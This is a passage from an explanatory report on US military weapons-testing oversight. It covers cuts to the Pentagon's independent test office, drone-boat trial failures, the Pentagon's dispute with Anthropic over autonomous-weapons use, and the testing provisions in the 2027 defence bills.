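Authorised civilian posts fell by 76%, while the total number of people fell by about half. Although the list of programmes also got shorter, the average number per person rose from about 2.8 to 3.8. These averages understate the increase in workload, because Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. Much of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. CBS News reported that the institute then received a notice ending all its work for DOT&E.

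Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops (Military Times, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) puts the expected saving at $300 million a year, and the August letter describes the budget cut as almost 80%. If both figures are right, the budget fell from roughly $375 million to about $75 million.

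President Trump's fiscal 2027 request, sent to Congress in April 2026, would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. That would leave about $125 million if the cut is measured from the old budget of about $375 million, and much less if it is measured from a budget that had already shrunk. Congress hasn't settled the amount. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had only a draft of the spending bill.

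Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that some former officials thought the cuts might worsen DOT&E's second opinions but doubted they would make weapons more dangerous. The services still run their own tests and safety reviews. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, other former officials said that fielding might speed up, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the Pentagon will eventually waste far more on faulty weapons than it saves from the cuts.

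The first group's point is more convincing for a truck than for an autonomous weapon. A safety office can check a truck's brakes without testing whether the truck helps win battles. The munition's recogniser both finds the tanks and makes the mistakes that kill farmers, so a weaker independent check of the weapon's effectiveness is also a weaker check of its safety.

GAO's review supports the critics, at least on the office's capacity. In passages quoted by the Office of Senator Warren, GAO found that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and for about two months they lacked access to the institute's central test data. The office also lost senior civilians whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. A junior official may find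 it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate.

The review doesn't show that a particular weapon has failed because of the cuts, and GAO notes that several factors contributed to the shorter list. The members of Congress complain that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and the members argue that he isn't doing so.

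### Faults found in tests and faults found in use

A failed test can be useful, because engineers can fix the fault before anyone depends on the weapon. Most public examples from 2025, which involve drones and drone boats, come from journalists.

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy trials off California. In one, a software fault stalled a drone boat, and another company's boat ran into it and jumped over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Crews rescued the captain. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software had shut down during a Navy exercise that May. The boats had rejected commands and idled as a fail-safe, which left them adrift where other vessels could hit them. Anduril replied that failures are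 a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

The tests caught these faults, and the last case also shows why testers have to examine fallbacks, since stopping may not be safe in a shipping lane. None of the three cases involved testing how well a weapon chooses targets, so they show more about how hard it is to make control software work at sea than about the risk to civilians.

Users found other faults in combat. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they had crashed and missed their targets, according to the same Wall Street Journal report. Ukrainian troops had effectively done part of the operational testing, under Russian jamming that would have been hard to reproduce on an American test range.

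The Patriot does not fit neatly into either group, because testers had found its misclassifications before the 2003 shootdowns. A record of test failures is therefore most useful if it also shows who had to correct each one and whether a later test confirmed the fix.

The Pentagon also struggled with Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field large numbers of cheap drones. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that technical and purchasing problems delayed deliveries, and that in 2025 the department dissolved the programme and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Those problems aren't evidence of too much testing. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies "do not consistently reflect leading practices", such as involving testers early. By August 2026 the department had not addressed any of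 GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

Involving testers early is one of the few reforms that might satisfy both sides. If a tester finds a fault in the munition's recogniser during design, fixing it requires some retraining, whereas the same fault may require a recall once the Army has bought 2,000 munitions.

### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, a memo from Hegseth, sets a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In the earlier example, running the 2,995 trials of one version of the munition alone took the test range 30 days. A general office assistant needs much less testing, but the goal leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves inside a weapon.

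The same memo gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can't use the contract to forbid a lawful use, even if it believes its model isn't good enough for that use. The law of war doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so the Pentagon's testers, lawyers and senior officials are left to decide whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon.

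### The dispute with Anthropic over who judges reliability

Anthropic's contract restricted the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum to accept all lawful uses, as Grantham-Philips explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the designation in court.

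Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. A developer is well placed to judge a model's weaknesses because it has the training data and thousands of internal test results, which the Pentagon's testers may lack. Their manual doesn't yet cover generative AI, so they also lack detailed procedures for checking the company's claim.

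The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Unlike a company's executives, elected leaders and the officials they appoint are answerable for how the country fights. The developer also sees only part of the system. It might know that Claude misreads 2% of ambiguous orders, but not that the weapon has a separate monitor that would catch most of those mistakes. A commander would also want to be sure that a supplier couldn't withdraw permission during a war.

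Aircraft manufacturers are a partial model for a compromise. They specify the speeds and loads at which an aircraft is safe, so an air force that exceeds those limits does so knowingly, but they don't decide which missions the aircraft flies. An AI developer could similarly be required to hand over its test results and state the conditions in which its model becomes unreliable. An independent tester could then check those limits in the complete weapon. The government would still make the decision, and it could use what the developer knows.

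It would also give more work to an office that has lost half its staff. The developer might still refuse to sell the model for that purpose, but that is a separate question from who should judge the model's reliability.

### A command that may buy and test its own drones

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the services' adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and that the department wants to link operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December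 and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June. DefenseScoop reports that the committee's version would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy drones. Hegseth's plan may differ, but if one four-star general both buys a munition and judges its operational tests, the command will recreate the conflict of interest that the 1983 law was meant to reduce.

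There is a reasonable case for giving the command some testing powers. The people who will use the drones know what they need, and a single command could test a recogniser once instead of having three services do it separately. Congress could allow this while requiring DOT&E to approve the test plans and report separately on the results. According to the November memo, if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

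In a June letter, Senator Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm during development, testing and fielding (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The same question applies to the new command. Such staff are more likely to get tractors included in the trials than people whose job is to deliver drones by October.

### What the 2027 defence bills would change

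The annual defence bill is Congress's main chance to turn the Pentagon's testing policy into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would codify the review of autonomous weapons, set requirements for testing them and create a central record of incidents. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

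Arms Control Today says the committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. A defence secretary would find it harder to abolish a review that is written into law, but the bill would also loosen some existing rules. The final committee text may differ on these details.

| | 2023 directive | Coons-Reed bill |
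|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research |
| Approval before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The under secretary for research, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | No fixed term | Three years |
| Exemption for supervised defence against fast or mass attacks | Only for staffed bases and crewed vehicles | Not limited to places with people in them |
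| Legal review before fielding | Still required under a waiver | The under secretary can temporarily waive an update during a conflict |
| DOT&E's role | Oversees standards and approves major programmes' test plans | Ensures that every covered system works in realistic conditions, however the Pentagon buys it |

The proposal in the last row would close the gap for middle-tier programmes. It would also make DOT&E responsible for far more systems than the 173 programmes now on its list, so it would have little effect without more staff.

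The changes in the first two rows would concentrate authority in the under secretary for research, who also promotes new technology across the department and is therefore knowledgeable but less detached. The under secretary for policy, who would no longer have a vote, is better placed to ask how allies would react if the munition hit a bus.

The bill's exemptions cover more requirements than the directive's. Under the directive, an exempt gun turret skips the senior review but still has to meet the testing rules. The bill's testing requirements wouldn't apply to an exempt turret, because it would fall outside the policy that triggers them. Other Pentagon rules could still require tests.

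One exemption in the bill depends on test results. It covers a weapon that no person continuously monitors, if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days. If an unsupervised turret made one wrong shot in 1,000 and a supervised one made three, the secretary could cite that comparison to exempt the unsupervised turret. The comparison would depend heavily on the test conditions, because almost any unsupervised weapon would look good next to one supervised by tired operators facing ten alerts at once.

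The incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If five drones from different programmes used the same navigation software and each made one unexplained turn a year, each team might dismiss its own case as a fluke, but a shared record would show five similar cases. Military units will report near misses only if doing so doesn't damage their commanders' careers, so the rules for reporting matter as much as the database.

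The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It directs the department to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. It could also make testing easier, because a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed regional test hubs and a national list of facilities that testers could use. More places to test would help with the munition, because its recogniser needs testing at many different sites more than repeated flights at one.

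Neither version appears to have become law by early December. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July but failed because it needed 60. POGO (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste, wrote in September that the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint version. No agreed text appears to be public. Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish before its term ends in early January.

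Until a new law passes, the U.S. Congress relies mainly on the waiver notices and yearly reports it already requires. These help its defence committees ask questions, but they don't provide test data, and a committee can't tell from a waiver notice whether the munition was ever test-flown over farmland. To find out, it needs testers who were free to request those flights and report what happened.
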